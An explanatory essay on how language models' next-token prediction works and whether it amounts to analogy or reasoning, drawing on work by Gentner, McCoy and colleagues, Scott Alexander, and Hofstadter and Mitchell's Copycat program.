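# Is next-token prediction a form of analogy, and does it amount to reasoning?

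## What next-token prediction is, and what the question asks

Next-token prediction is the task of assigning a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks that developers train mainly on this task, using very large collections of text. The trained models also write their answers one piece at a time. Those answers now include working software and solutions to open problems in mathematics, and people disagree about how training on such a simple task could produce such results. On one view, a model handles a new text by analogy with the text it was trained on, much as a person handles a new situation by analogy with past ones. Critics reply that such prediction is only statistics, and that statistics is neither an algorithm nor logic.

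Next-token prediction began as a guessing game. Around 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a hidden passage letter by letter, correcting each wrong guess, to measure how much information English carries. *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), describes training a language model as the same game, except that a machine does the guessing and the passage is billions of words long. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cites a 2022 experiment in which language models beat humans at predicting the next token of web text, though the models' wider general knowledge may explain part of the gap.

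### From scores to text

A token is a word or a piece of a word. English tokens mostly coincide with words, while other languages break up more finely: Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of a paper by Einstein. For every token in its vocabulary the network computes a score, which can be any real number, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

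p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score for token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can change. Suppose the text so far is "so long and thanks for", and shrink the vocabulary to four words:

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
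| your | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

A temperature of 1 (T = 1) leaves the model's scores unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely token, and near zero the model picks that token every time. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal.

The loss measures the model's prediction error during training. At each position in the text, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the passage continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82; if it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. If the model had given the correct token a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. The training procedure averages the loss over many positions and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its computation, to lower that average. The formula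 has no term for grammar, arithmetic or truth, so these affect the loss only where they help predict the next token. That happens fairly often. For example, a network that can do the arithmetic will better predict what follows "The square root of 4 is".

To generate text, a program draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until the network produces a token that marks the end. So "next-token prediction" covers both a way of training a network and a way of generating text. In training, the network always works from the true preceding text, even where it would have guessed differently, while in generation it works from its own output, including its mistakes. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* argues that critics conflate the two. A model that cannot revise an error it has already written has a different fault from a model that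 never learned the task from correct text.

The network is nearly always a transformer. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and other units then transform the vector at each position separately. Some heads link the object of a sentence to its verb, and others link "her" to an earlier "she". The model computes the scores for the next token from the final layer's vector at the last position. The weights stay fixed after training. A model can still learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, but only the vectors change, and the model loses what it learned when the conversation ends.

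### What later training changes

A network that has been through only this process is called a base model, and it does little except continue text. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes installing GPT-2, an early and weak base model from OpenAI, and typing "who was the president in 1880". The model treated the question as the opening of a sentence and continued it with a garbled clause in which the first president to resign under fire wins election to Congress in 1887.

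Developers therefore train further. Instruction tuning continues next-token prediction on a collection of requests and good responses. Preference alignment then raises the probability of answers that human or machine judges preferred and lowers the probability of those they rejected. The last stage that Jurafsky and Martin describe is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, chiefly mathematics, where the model receives a reward for a correct response as a whole. Models now also learn to write a chain of thought by default, which is a series of intermediate steps before the answer. These steps are added to the text so far, so every later token can depend on them.

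Piper concludes that today's assistants are not simply next-token predictors. One reader of The Argument objected that models are next-token predictors at every stage, since later training only shifts the distribution. Both have a point, because later training changes what the probabilities mean but not the output format. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a tutorial, describes the same softmax output in reinforcement learning terms, with the text so far as a state, each possible token as an action, and the model as a policy for choosing among actions. After such training, a probability of 0.44 partly reflects which choices led to reward and is no longer an estimate of how often people continue a text that way, so "prediction" describes it only loosely.

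### Objective, mechanism and achievement

"It just predicts the next token" can be an answer to three different questions. The first is about the objective, or what training rewards. For pretraining, the stage before any of these additions, the loss formula is a complete answer. The second is about the mechanism, or what computation the trained weights carry out. No engineer wrote that computation down, so researchers have to discover it by experiment. The third is about what the generated text achieves, such as whether a program runs or a proof holds.

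Achievement is the easiest of these to check, but it doesn't show how a model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The proof is correct regardless of how the model produced it. But Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, points out in the same article that a model might be right for the wrong reasons, and that this matters to people who want to trust it on the next problem, perhaps one nobody can check.

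Inferring the mechanism from the objective is even riskier. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a system cannot have some cognitive capacity because it can be described in low-level terms, such as next-token prediction or linear algebra. The description may be true, but the conclusion also requires that nothing fitting the description could have the capacity, and critics seldom defend that premise. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) observes that researchers know the objective, the data and the architecture, but still fail to predict from them which abilities will appear.

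A careful version of the "just prediction" view avoids the fallacy. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) quotes Shanahan's claim that a great many tasks that demand intelligence in humans reduce to next-token prediction, given a good enough model. This claim is about the tasks and is compatible with almost any account of how the model performs them.

### Alexander's argument from levels

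Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on the blog Astral Codex Ten in February 2026 as a follow-up to Piper, generalizes the distinction between objective and mechanism by describing parallel levels in people and machines. Evolution shaped the human genome, and AI companies design models. Because the genome couldn't hold everything a person needs, evolution supplied learning algorithms. According to a theory neuroscientists call predictive coding, the most powerful of these adjusts the brain by comparing predicted sense data with what arrives. Next-token prediction is the counterpart that companies supplied to models. The last level is whatever the learning built. A child learns addition partly because it helps the child predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but an adult doing sums is carrying the one, not predicting anyone's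 speech or thinking about reproduction, the only thing evolution selected for. Alexander concludes that people and models are both predictors at the level of the learning algorithm, and that both are something more at the level of what the learning built.

The essay's best evidence is a case where the task really is next-token prediction. Anthropic researchers studied how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the model represents the number of characters in the line as a position along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating such curves. Training on prediction had produced a geometric method of counting rather than a table of how often a line break follows each token.

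This seems right as a reply to the word "just". But Alexander also wants it to show that the learned processes in humans and AIs "look like good, normal thinking", and distinguishing the levels cannot show that. If the objective does not determine the mechanism, the mechanism could still be a disappointing one. The comparison with brains is shaky too. Alexander admits that the evolution analogy is "slightly off", because it compares the outer process in humans with the inner one in machines, and a reader at Astral Codex Ten objected that most theories of predictive coding do not treat it as all of human cognition. Even if brains and models solved closely matching problems, they might use different methods. Commentators on the use of language models in linguistics have stressed that point, and *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to them, agrees that anyone drawing such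 comparisons must say which level they concern.

A more damaging objection comes from experiment. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that training a model to predict the next token shapes how it works, much as birds that live off buried seeds have better spatial memory than relatives that don't. They tested models on tasks where probability should not matter. One was the shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so each message has exactly one correct decoding. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

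Bayes' rule shows why a predictor might behave like this. The most probable output given an input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

For a cipher, the first factor should rule out every output but one, so the second makes no difference. If the network has learned the first factor imperfectly, several candidates remain, and their ordinary frequency in text decides which one it produces. McCoy and colleagues claim that the network's errors fall where this analysis predicts, not that it literally multiplies the two factors. How common the task is also matters, which it would not for a program that simply counted back through the alphabet. GPT-4 could undo a shift of 13 places, which internet forums use to hide spoilers, but with a shift of 12 it turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

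Reinforcement learning weakened the effect without removing it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show...*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason through chains of thought. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. On some tasks the effect appeared in the number of tokens o1 used rather than in its accuracy. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task, almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but used far more tokens. Both models are old now, so we can infer little about current systems from these percentages. The acronym result still suggests that a perfect score would not prove the effect was gone.

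McCoy and colleagues argue about which tasks are harder for a model, not which are impossible, so Alexander's case against saying that models "just" predict the next token survives. Alexander also allows that some differences between people and machines come from what each learned to predict. But the work by McCoy and colleagues does rule out any suggestion that the training objective is irrelevant once training is over. The objective doesn't reveal the model's mechanism, but it helps predict where the mechanism is likely to fail, and those failures are evidence about what the mechanism is. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models probably perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which is something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching.

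Analogy is another candidate for that middle ground, and it raises two questions. The first is whether a trained model handles new text by applying relations from cases it has encountered to cases with different parts, or whether it does something simpler, such as finding a near-copy, or stricter, such as following a general rule. The second is whether an analogical mechanism would count for or against the claim that the model reasons.

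## How analogy differs from pattern completion

Pattern completion means filling in the missing part of something based on its similarity to patterns encountered before. This covers both a parrot repeating a phrase and a physicist modelling the atom on the solar system, so anyone asking whether next-token prediction works by analogy has to distinguish between kinds of pattern completion. Psychologists who study analogy and linguists who study word formation have drawn most of the useful distinctions. A letter puzzle from the psychological research, "If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?", helps to separate five operations.

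### Five ways to finish one puzzle

Verbatim recall reproduces whatever followed the same text before. Researchers have published puzzles of this kind for decades, so a language model may have stored the usual answer, ijl. If someone changes the letters to a combination that nobody has published, the model cannot get the answer by recall.

Completion by similarity doesn't need an exact match. It compares the new case with many remembered instances, called exemplars, and takes the outcome best supported by the closest ones. But it can only produce an outcome that some exemplar already has. If memory holds only abc with the outcome "ends in d", the completion for ijk is ijd. To produce ijl, memory must contain that string or record outcomes more abstractly, such as "the last letter moves up one".

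A proportional analogy has the form a : b :: c : d. The solver finds a relation between a and b, then constructs a d that has the same relation to c, so d can be something that appears in none of the examples. In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Gentner (1983) gives the example 3 : 6 :: 2 : 4, where the relation is "twice as great as". The analogy 3 : 6 :: 200 : 400 is just as good, even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. The form doesn't specify which relation to carry over. "Replace the last letter by its successor" and "replace the last letter by d" both turn abc into abd, but the first turns ijk into ijl and the second turns it into ijd.

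Gentner's structure-mapping theory gives a way to choose, because it matches systems of relations and ignores the attributes of individual objects. Each letter in abc succeeds the one before it, and the same holds in ijk, so a corresponds to i, b to j and c to k. Changing c to d applies the successor relation already present in both strings, whereas the letter d is an isolated fact, so the theory favors ijl.

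That solution depends on a description of the strings that already includes "successor". In fluid analogy, the solver builds the description while making the comparison, and revises it if the comparison goes badly. For ijk, the description needs hardly any revision and the answer is again ijl. But aabbcc becomes aabbcd if the solver reads it letter by letter, and aabbdd if the solver regroups it as three pairs. *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, 1998) gives aabbdd as an example of the output of Copycat, a program that Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter designed for such puzzles.

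Given the right memory, all five operations can produce ijl, so a correct answer to a familiar puzzle is very weak evidence about which of them produced it.

### What similarity can do without relations

Psychologists have an exact model of completion by similarity. *The generalized context model*, as *The generalized context model* (2012) describes it, assumes that people store individual examples of a category, such as birds, and classify new objects by their similarity to the stored ones. Nosofsky (1988) treats similarity as an exponential function of psychological distance, so it falls off quickly as two things become less alike. The probability of outcome y for a new case x is then

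P(y | x) = Σ_(i with outcome y) exp(−c · d(x, i)) / Σ_(all j) exp(−c · d(x, j))

Here d is the distance between the new case and an exemplar, and c is a sensitivity setting. The top sum is over the exemplars that had outcome y, and the bottom sum is over all the exemplars.

For example, English adjectives can take either -ity or -ness to form nouns. Suppose an invented adjective has one neighbor at distance 1 that takes -ness, and four neighbors at distance 2 that take -ity. With c = 1, the -ness neighbor contributes exp(−1), or 0.368, and the -ity neighbors together contribute 4 × exp(−2), or 0.541. So -ity is more likely, with a probability of 0.541 / 0.909, or about 0.60.

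The sensitivity setting can reverse this result. At c = 0 distance makes no difference, and -ity gets 0.80 because it has four of the five exemplars. Once c exceeds about 1.39, the single close neighbor outweighs the other four. As c grows without limit only the nearest exemplar matters, which for a case already in memory is the same as verbatim recall. (The formula also has the same form as the softmax, with c in the place of 1/T, but that alone is no evidence that a language model stores exemplars.)

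So far each neighboring word has counted once, however common it is, which linguists call counting by type. Counting by token gives frequent words more weight. A token here is a single occurrence of a word, not the unit of text a language model reads. If the -ness neighbor counts five times because it is common, it contributes 1.839, and -ness becomes the more likely suffix, with a probability of about 0.77.

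Whether a model counts types (distinct words) or tokens (occurrences) also makes a difference with real vocabulary. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues invented the adjective "pepulative" in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024). In their text collection, adjectives ending in -lative had 88 nouns in -ity and 27 in -ness, and an exemplar model that counted types produced -ity. But some of the adjectives most similar to "pepulative" had very common nouns in -ness, such as "manipulativeness", which occurred 1,544 times, compared with 26 for "manipulativity". When the same model counted tokens, it produced -ness. Earlier research had concluded that people generalize by type, so how a system counts is one clue to whether it generalizes as people do.

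Linguists count this as analogy. Hofmann and colleagues define an analogy as inferring a new form x from forms a, b and c, where x is to c as b is to a, and c is similar to a. The suffix in their examples is itself a relation between an adjective and a noun, which is why an exemplar model can produce a noun nobody has written before. But Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines it as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not those elements are similar. The likeness between "pepulative" and "manipulative" is required under the linguists' definition but optional under Gentner's. Evidence that a language model uses analogy in the linguists' sense therefore doesn't show that it can see the analogy between an atom and a solar system.

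### How structure mapping works

Gentner's 1983 theory describes a situation in terms of objects, attributes and relations. An attribute applies to one object, as in YELLOW(sun). A relation connects two or more, as in REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun). Higher-order relations connect other relations, as when the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve. Making an analogy means pairing the objects of a familiar situation, the base, with those of the situation to be explained, the target, then carrying over relations where possible and dropping attributes. Relations that belong to an interconnected system take priority, a preference Gentner calls systematicity.

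In Rutherford's comparison of the atom with the solar system, the nucleus corresponds to the sun and an electron to a planet. The sun's color does not carry over to the nucleus. The sun is also more massive and hotter than a planet, but only "more massive than" carries over, even though the two relations have the same form. Mass is part of a system with force, distance and motion, and if the planet were the more massive body, the sun would revolve around it. "Hotter than" does not carry over because temperature is not part of that system.

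Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, turn the theory into four conditions that a program either implements or doesn't:

- Each element has at most one counterpart.
- If two relations match, the things they relate match in the same roles.
- Connected systems of relations take priority over isolated ones.
- The mapping can yield a statement about the target that was not there before.

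The last condition involves completion. Donvito and Lieto's example compares electrons in a circuit with people moving through subway tunnels. A tight barrier at the entrance reduces the flow of people. If a resistor corresponds to the barrier, then adding one should reduce the current. The base contains a statement connected to the matched system, the target lacks the corresponding statement, and the analogy supplies it. Gentner's 2025 article calls this "structural completion". Burns and Holyoak, in *Competing Models of Analogy* (1994), use the term "analogical pattern completion" for a procedure that copies a statement from one case to the other and substitutes the corresponding parts.

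Analogy is a kind of pattern completion, but it completes a pattern of relations rather than relying on surface similarity. It is also fallible, and Gentner stresses that it is inductive and that people have to check its conclusions against what they know of the target.

People often use the two kinds of completion in sequence. Gentner describes a 2015 experiment by Trench and Minervino, who asked participants to make a persuasive case about an invented situation that resembled the plot of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% of participants used the film when the situation also shared its surface features, and 30% did when only the relations matched. Surface similarity largely determines which past case a person recalls, and relations determine how they can then use it. A system that retrieves by surface similarity may therefore still reason by analogy afterwards.

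### Who writes the description?

Structure mapping starts from a finished description of each case. The program that implements it, the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), takes two sets of statements and finds the best alignment between them. In some experiments people wrote those statements, and in others other programs produced them.

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) objected that this leaves out the most important part of the process. Someone has to decide which facts about suns and atoms to include and how to express them. They call this high-level perception and argue that it cannot be separated from the rest of thinking, even in principle, so no "representation module" could supply ready-made descriptions. In their view, a model of analogy has to build its descriptions as it goes.

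Forbus and colleagues replied that two processes can depend on each other and still be distinct, as breathing and blood circulation are. A program can build a rough description, compare it with another, and use the result to improve the rough one. They pointed to Phineas, a program that learned physical theories this way. In one run, Phineas had no theory of heat and received the temperature changes of a hot brick in cold water. It found a stored case in which liquid flowed until two pressures were equal, used SME to apply that explanation to the brick and water, and proposed a new process equivalent to heat flow. It filled in the missing details from background knowledge and tested the result by simulation.

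Forbus and colleagues also argued that Copycat was open to the same charge, because its designers had decided by hand which concepts could stand in for which others, and how readily. Suppose "abc" becomes "abd", and the puzzle is whether "Mercury, Venus, Earth" should become "Mercury, Venus, Mars" or "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter". According to Forbus and colleagues, SME could choose Mars if it were given the order of the letters and of the planets, but Copycat would need someone to have programmed in beforehand that alphabetical order can correspond to distance from the sun.

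This is a good argument against Copycat, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. SME normally matches relations only if they are identical. Forbus and colleagues explain that it would fail to match "Fred is louder than Gina" with "Bruno is bigger than Peewee" if the descriptions used two separate relations, LOUDER and BIGGER. It would succeed if they used one relation, GREATER, applied to loudness in one case and size in the other. Whoever chooses the notation has therefore already found part of the analogy. Forbus and colleagues recognize this, and want programs that can re-express their own descriptions.

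Burns and Holyoak's experiment shows the same dependence. They gave letter puzzles to ACME, another general mapping program, using only concepts that Copycat also had. For "abc becomes abd; kji becomes ?", ACME first answered kjh, which is also common among people. To get lji, another common answer, Burns and Holyoak made the program favor matching the start of one string with the end of the other. To get kjj, they deleted the statements linking k and j. ACME also gave kjl, which some people give but Copycat cannot. These results are decent evidence that one general mapping procedure can handle puzzles it was not designed for. But Burns and Holyoak changed ACME's viewpoint by hand, whereas Copycat changes its own during a run, and they left out puzzles that depend on grouping letters.

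Neither side denies that comparison can change how people see a case. In an experiment cited by Forbus and colleagues, people who compared an ambiguous figure with a three-pronged one reported that it had three prongs, while those who compared it with a four-pronged one reported four. The two sides disagree about whether mapping can be studied apart from such changes. Forbus and colleagues have the better case here, since SME and ACME are both useful as separate parts. But Chalmers and colleagues identified a real gap in explaining where the descriptions come from. Language models don't have this gap in the same form, because they receive text rather than prepared statements about objects and relations. If they map relations at all, they must have learned to represent those relations in training too.

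### Chairs, shadows and rules

Hofstadter uses "analogy" much more broadly than Gentner does. In *Presidential Lectures*, he insists that recognizing anything as a member of a category means making an analogy. No chair is exactly like any earlier chair, so seeing a new one as a chair means matching it inexactly to an old mental category.

Gentner's 1983 paper sorts comparisons by what they carry over, which gives a narrower answer:

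| Comparison | Attributes shared | Relations shared | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Many | Many | Another star system is like our solar system |
| Analogy | Few | Many | The atom is like our solar system |
| Abstraction | Few | Many | The atom is a central force system |
| Mere appearance | Many | Few | A sunflower looks like the sun |
| Anomaly | Few | Few | Coffee is like the solar system |

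An ordinary new chair is literally similar to earlier chairs because it shares both attributes (legs and a back) and relations (it supports a sitter) with them. A tree stump that a hiker uses as a chair is closer to analogy, because it shares only the relation to the sitter. Hofstadter gives a clearer example, the green patch under a tree after a snowfall, which could be called a "snow shadow". The patch isn't dark like an ordinary shadow, but in both cases an object has blocked something on its way to the ground. So some categorization is analogy even in Gentner's sense, but much of it is not. The border is blurred because Gentner treats literal similarity and analogy as the ends of a continuum.

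Another theory explains metaphor as categorization, rather than categorization as analogy. Donvito and Lieto describe an account on which "my job is a jail" places the job in an improvised category of confining things. If categorization is really analogy, and metaphorical comparison is really categorization, then "analogy" and "categorization" no longer name different mechanisms.

Applying a rule to a new case is harder to classify. "The atom is a central force system" supports many of the same conclusions as the comparison with the solar system, and both carry relations across. Their rows in the table differ only in the examples, but their bases are different. The solar system is a particular thing with a yellow sun that the mapping has to discard, while a central force system is already abstract. Gentner sees a continuum here as well, from analogies to general laws, as the objects in the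 base become more like variables. A learner can also move along it, starting with an analogy and ending up with something very like a rule. Gentner's 2025 article reports that comparing two cases makes their common structure easier to notice, and that people may then store that structure as an abstract schema.

In Hofstadter's sense of analogy, the claim that language models work by analogy would exclude almost nothing beyond verbatim recall. Even a system that follows explicit rules has to recognize that a new case falls under one of them, and that recognition would count as analogy. Hofstadter admits that the view may be "overly ambitious", and hopes it will turn out to be a good idea that at first claimed too much territory. Such a broad view is reasonable as a research program, but as a hypothesis about a particular network it gives an experimenter nothing to test. Forbus and colleagues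 made a related complaint, calling analogy as high-level perception "too vague to be useful as a technical proposal".

Gentner's sense of analogy is stricter. It excludes verbatim recall, completion based on surface similarity, and the use of a general rule that no longer depends on any particular case. Evidence can therefore count against the claim that a prediction is an analogy in this sense.

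### Telling analogy from a rule

Regular cases don't distinguish a rule from an exemplar model, because both predict the same result. English adjectives in -ish take -ness, as in "selfishness", and Hofmann and colleagues found no exceptions among 1,502 such nouns in their data. Both a rule and an exemplar model would predict -ness for the next one. Nosofsky and Johansen showed that similarity to exemplars can produce a wide range of seemingly rule-governed behavior, provided that attention to different features can vary. If only the suffix counts toward distance, every -ish adjective has zero distance from every other, and the exemplar formula always produces -ness without containing any statement about -ish.

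It is more useful to check whether the response still depends on facts about old cases that the rule leaves out. A rule that adds -ness to -ish adjectives applies in the same way to common and rare words, whereas a system that relies on remembered words should be more confident about "selfishness" than about a noun that it has processed twice. Hofmann and colleagues used this contrast to test GPT-J, an openly available language model. They also considered a mixed theory, in which rules produce the regular forms and memory supplies the exceptions, so word frequency should affect only the exceptions.

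Frequency effects show that remembered cases contribute to the answer, but not whether a rule also contributes. A system could have a rule and also remember the forms it encounters most often, and its confidence would still rise with frequency. Frequency effects also do not distinguish analogy in Gentner's sense from plain similarity to exemplars.

To distinguish analogy from pattern completion, an experimenter needs a case where surface likeness and relations lead to different matches. Forbus and colleagues describe two pictures, one of a robot repairing something and one of a person repairing a robot. People can match the robot with the robot, or the repairer with the repairer. They usually match the repairers, but Gentner's 2025 article lists it as a standard finding that mapping becomes harder when similar objects play different roles.

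The letter puzzle can be adapted in the same way. Take "abc becomes abd; cde becomes ?". The letter c, which changed in the first string, now begins the second. A system that relies on surface likeness may turn c into d again and answer dde. A rule such as "replace the last letter by its successor" gives cdf, and should be no less reliable here than on ijk. Analogy in Gentner's sense also gives cdf, but with more errors or hesitation than on ijk, because the familiar c draws attention to the wrong position. A solver that dropped every attribute perfectly would not show this difference, and only an examination of how it computed its answers could distinguish it from a rule.

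## How Copycat makes analogies, and what it did and did not foresee

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, started the Copycat project in 1983 and developed the program with Mitchell. Copycat solves letter puzzles by making a very large number of small random choices that together produce an answer. No part of the program contains a procedure for solving a whole puzzle. Yet its better answers are analogies in Gentner's sense, since they carry relations from one string to another. Copycat is therefore evidence that a statistical process can make analogies.

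Hofstadter used the puzzles as a model of thinking in general. In *The Copycat Project* (1984), a memo from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, he called analogy "the driving force behind cognition" and expected reasoning, planning and language to grow out of it.

### Slippage

In *The Copycat Project*, a 1995 book chapter with the same main title as the memo, Hofstadter and Mitchell use a puzzle to explain what they wanted the program to do: if aabc becomes aabd, what does ijkk become? Changing the last letter to its successor gives ijkl, which ignores the doubled k. Many people prefer to change both k's and answer ijll, replacing the concept "letter" with the concept "group of letters".

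Some people also want to account for the doubled a. They match aa with kk, which is at the opposite end of its string, so c matches i. That suggests reading ijkk backward, so that the letters run down the alphabet instead of up. Then i changes to its predecessor, and the answer is hjkk.

Hofstadter and Mitchell call these replacements slippages and stress that a slippage needs a reason. The doubled k in ijkk is one such reason. Nothing about ijk suggests reading it backward, so hjk would be a bizarre answer to the simpler puzzle. They wanted a program that would let concepts slip only under this kind of pressure.

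### The parts of the program

The Slipnet is a network of about 60 concepts, including the 26 letters, the numbers 1 to 3, "leftmost", "successor", "group" and "opposite". Each concept has an activation, a number that represents how relevant it currently is. Activation rises when the program finds an instance of the concept in the puzzle, spreads to nearby concepts, and decays if nothing renews it. Links between concepts vary in length, and the shorter the link, the more easily one concept can slip into the other.

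These lengths change during a run. Each link is labeled with a concept, and the link shortens when that concept becomes active. "Opposite" labels the links between left and right, successor and predecessor, and first and last, so all three shorten when it becomes active. If the program has just matched the left end of one string with the right end of another, it therefore becomes more likely to match successor with predecessor too.

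Each concept also has a fixed conceptual depth, which Hofstadter and Mitchell assigned by judging how far the concept is from direct perception. "Opposite" is deeper than "successor", which is deeper than the letter a. Deep concepts lose activation slowly and resist slipping, because good analogies usually preserve deep concepts and vary superficial ones. This ranking often agrees with Gentner's preference for higher-order relations, but Hofstadter and Mitchell rank "first in the alphabet", an attribute of a single letter, above the relation "successor".

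The Workspace holds the puzzle, which starts as three strings of letters with almost no description beyond each letter's identity and position. The program then builds bonds between neighboring letters, groups of bonded letters, and bridges from a letter or group in one string to its counterpart in another. The bridge between aa and kk rests on an identity (both are groups of one repeated letter) and on a slippage from leftmost to rightmost. It ignores the difference between the letters a and k. Incompatible structures compete, and a structure is more likely to win if it involves deep concepts and fits well with the existing structures.

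Small pieces of code called codelets do all the building. One codelet might find that the two r's in mrrjjj match and propose a bond, another might estimate how well the bond would fit, and a third might build it. The program keeps codelets in a pool called the Coderack and picks them at random, with each codelet's chance proportional to a number called its urgency. If the pool held three codelets with urgencies of 6, 3 and 1, their chances of being picked next would be 60%, 30% and 10%, before any adjustment for temperature.

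Copycat picks the next codelet at random, weighted by urgency, so that even the least urgent ones get a chance to run. Each line of inquiry therefore advances at a speed that matches its estimated promise. The program can run quick tests on many possibilities and examine further only those that pass. What it finds also affects which concepts in the Slipnet are active, and active concepts add codelets of their own. For example, after finding a few successor bonds, the program starts searching for more.

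Copycat's temperature runs from 100 down to 0. It measures how little coherent structure the program has built and sets how random the program's choices are. If one letter in the Workspace is twice as salient as another, a codelet is twice as likely to choose it at a medium temperature. At a high temperature the two letters are almost equally likely to be chosen, and at a low temperature the odds favor the more salient one by much more than two to one. So the program explores widely while it has found little, and becomes harder to divert as a coherent interpretation develops.

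### From xyz to wyz

Copycat's best-known puzzle is "abc becomes abd; xyz becomes ?". *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts* (Mitchell and Hofstadter, 1989) shows one run on this puzzle stage by stage.

The temperature starts at 100. The program builds a few bonds and a bridge from c to z, since both are rightmost, and the temperature drops to 76. "Successor" is now active, so the program finds further successor bonds more easily, and the temperature drops to 71. It then groups abc and xyz as sequences that rise from left to right, connects a with x, b with y and c with z, and describes the change from abc to abd as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor". No concept has had to slip, and the temperature is almost zero.

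But z has no successor, so the program cannot apply its rule. Many people answer xya. Mitchell and Hofstadter ruled out that answer by making the alphabet stop at z, so that the solver would have to find another way to see the problem.

The failure raises the temperature back to 100, which makes existing structures easy to break, and the bridge from a to x soon breaks. The program also activates the concept Z, which caused the failure. Activation spreads from Z to "last in the alphabet", and from there to "first in the alphabet", which describes a. After some unsuccessful attempts, the program builds a bridge from a to z, with leftmost slipping to rightmost and first slipping to last.

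The rest of the interpretation now changes to fit. The bonds in xyz reverse, so the string becomes a sequence running down the alphabet from right to left, and the temperature falls to 60 and then lower. "Rightmost" has slipped to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor", so the rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor". The program answers wyz. In effect, it has treated the strings as mirror images, with abc at one end of the alphabet and xyz at the other.

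This run was unusually successful, since Copycat rarely produced wyz at the time. More often it answered xyd or yyz, or left xyz unchanged, and in most runs the bridge from a to z either never formed or soon broke. The recovery also relied on the designers having built the program so that a failure raises the temperature and activates whatever caused it. But nobody had told the program to reverse the string. The reversal followed from one bridge and its effects on the Slipnet.

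### Obvious answers and elegant ones

Because Copycat is random, a single run says little about it. fargonauts' *Copycat*, a public reimplementation in Python, gives this sample output for ten runs on "abc becomes abd; ppqqrr becomes ?":

| Answer | Runs | Average time | Average final temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ppqqss | 6 | 869 | 23.4 |
| ppqqrs | 4 | 439 | 37.3 |

The first answer changes the last pair of letters, and the second changes only the last letter. According to the project's documentation, a higher count means an answer is more obvious, and a lower temperature means it is more elegant. The difference between six and four is too small to mean much. The difference in time makes sense, since the program has more to build if it treats the pairs as units.

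The most common answer is not always the one with the lowest temperature. In *The Right Concept at the Right Time*, Mitchell and Hofstadter (1990) ran "abc becomes abd; mrrjjj becomes ?" about 650 times and got nine different answers. The most common was mrrkkk, with an average final temperature of 42. The much subtler mrrjjjj was less common but had an average of 14, by far the lowest. The groups in mrrjjj have lengths 1, 2 and 3, which rise in order like the letters of abc, so mrrjjjj raises the last length from 3 to 4. Copycat normally gives little weight to length, and most runs ended with an easier answer.

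Copycat could not explain what made mrrjjjj a better answer. Marshall's *Metacat Home Page* points out that the program had no insight into how it reached its answers and could not explain the differences between them. Marshall's successor program, Metacat, records its own processing and can use that record to compare answers or break out of a repetitive cycle.

### Where language models resemble it

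Hofstadter and Mitchell wrote long before today's language models, so the comparisons that follow are not theirs, except where they discuss the neural networks of their time.

Hofstadter and Mitchell called Copycat's architecture emergent, meaning that its overall behavior is a statistical consequence of many small computations. That is also a fair description of a neural network, but the two are statistical in different senses. Copycat makes random choices that balance out over a run. A language model uses regularities it has learned from text, and computing the next token's scores requires no random choices. Copycat shows that a process can be statistical in its parts and still produce analogies, so being statistical doesn't by definition rule out making analogies. It isn't evidence that learning the statistics of text produces them.

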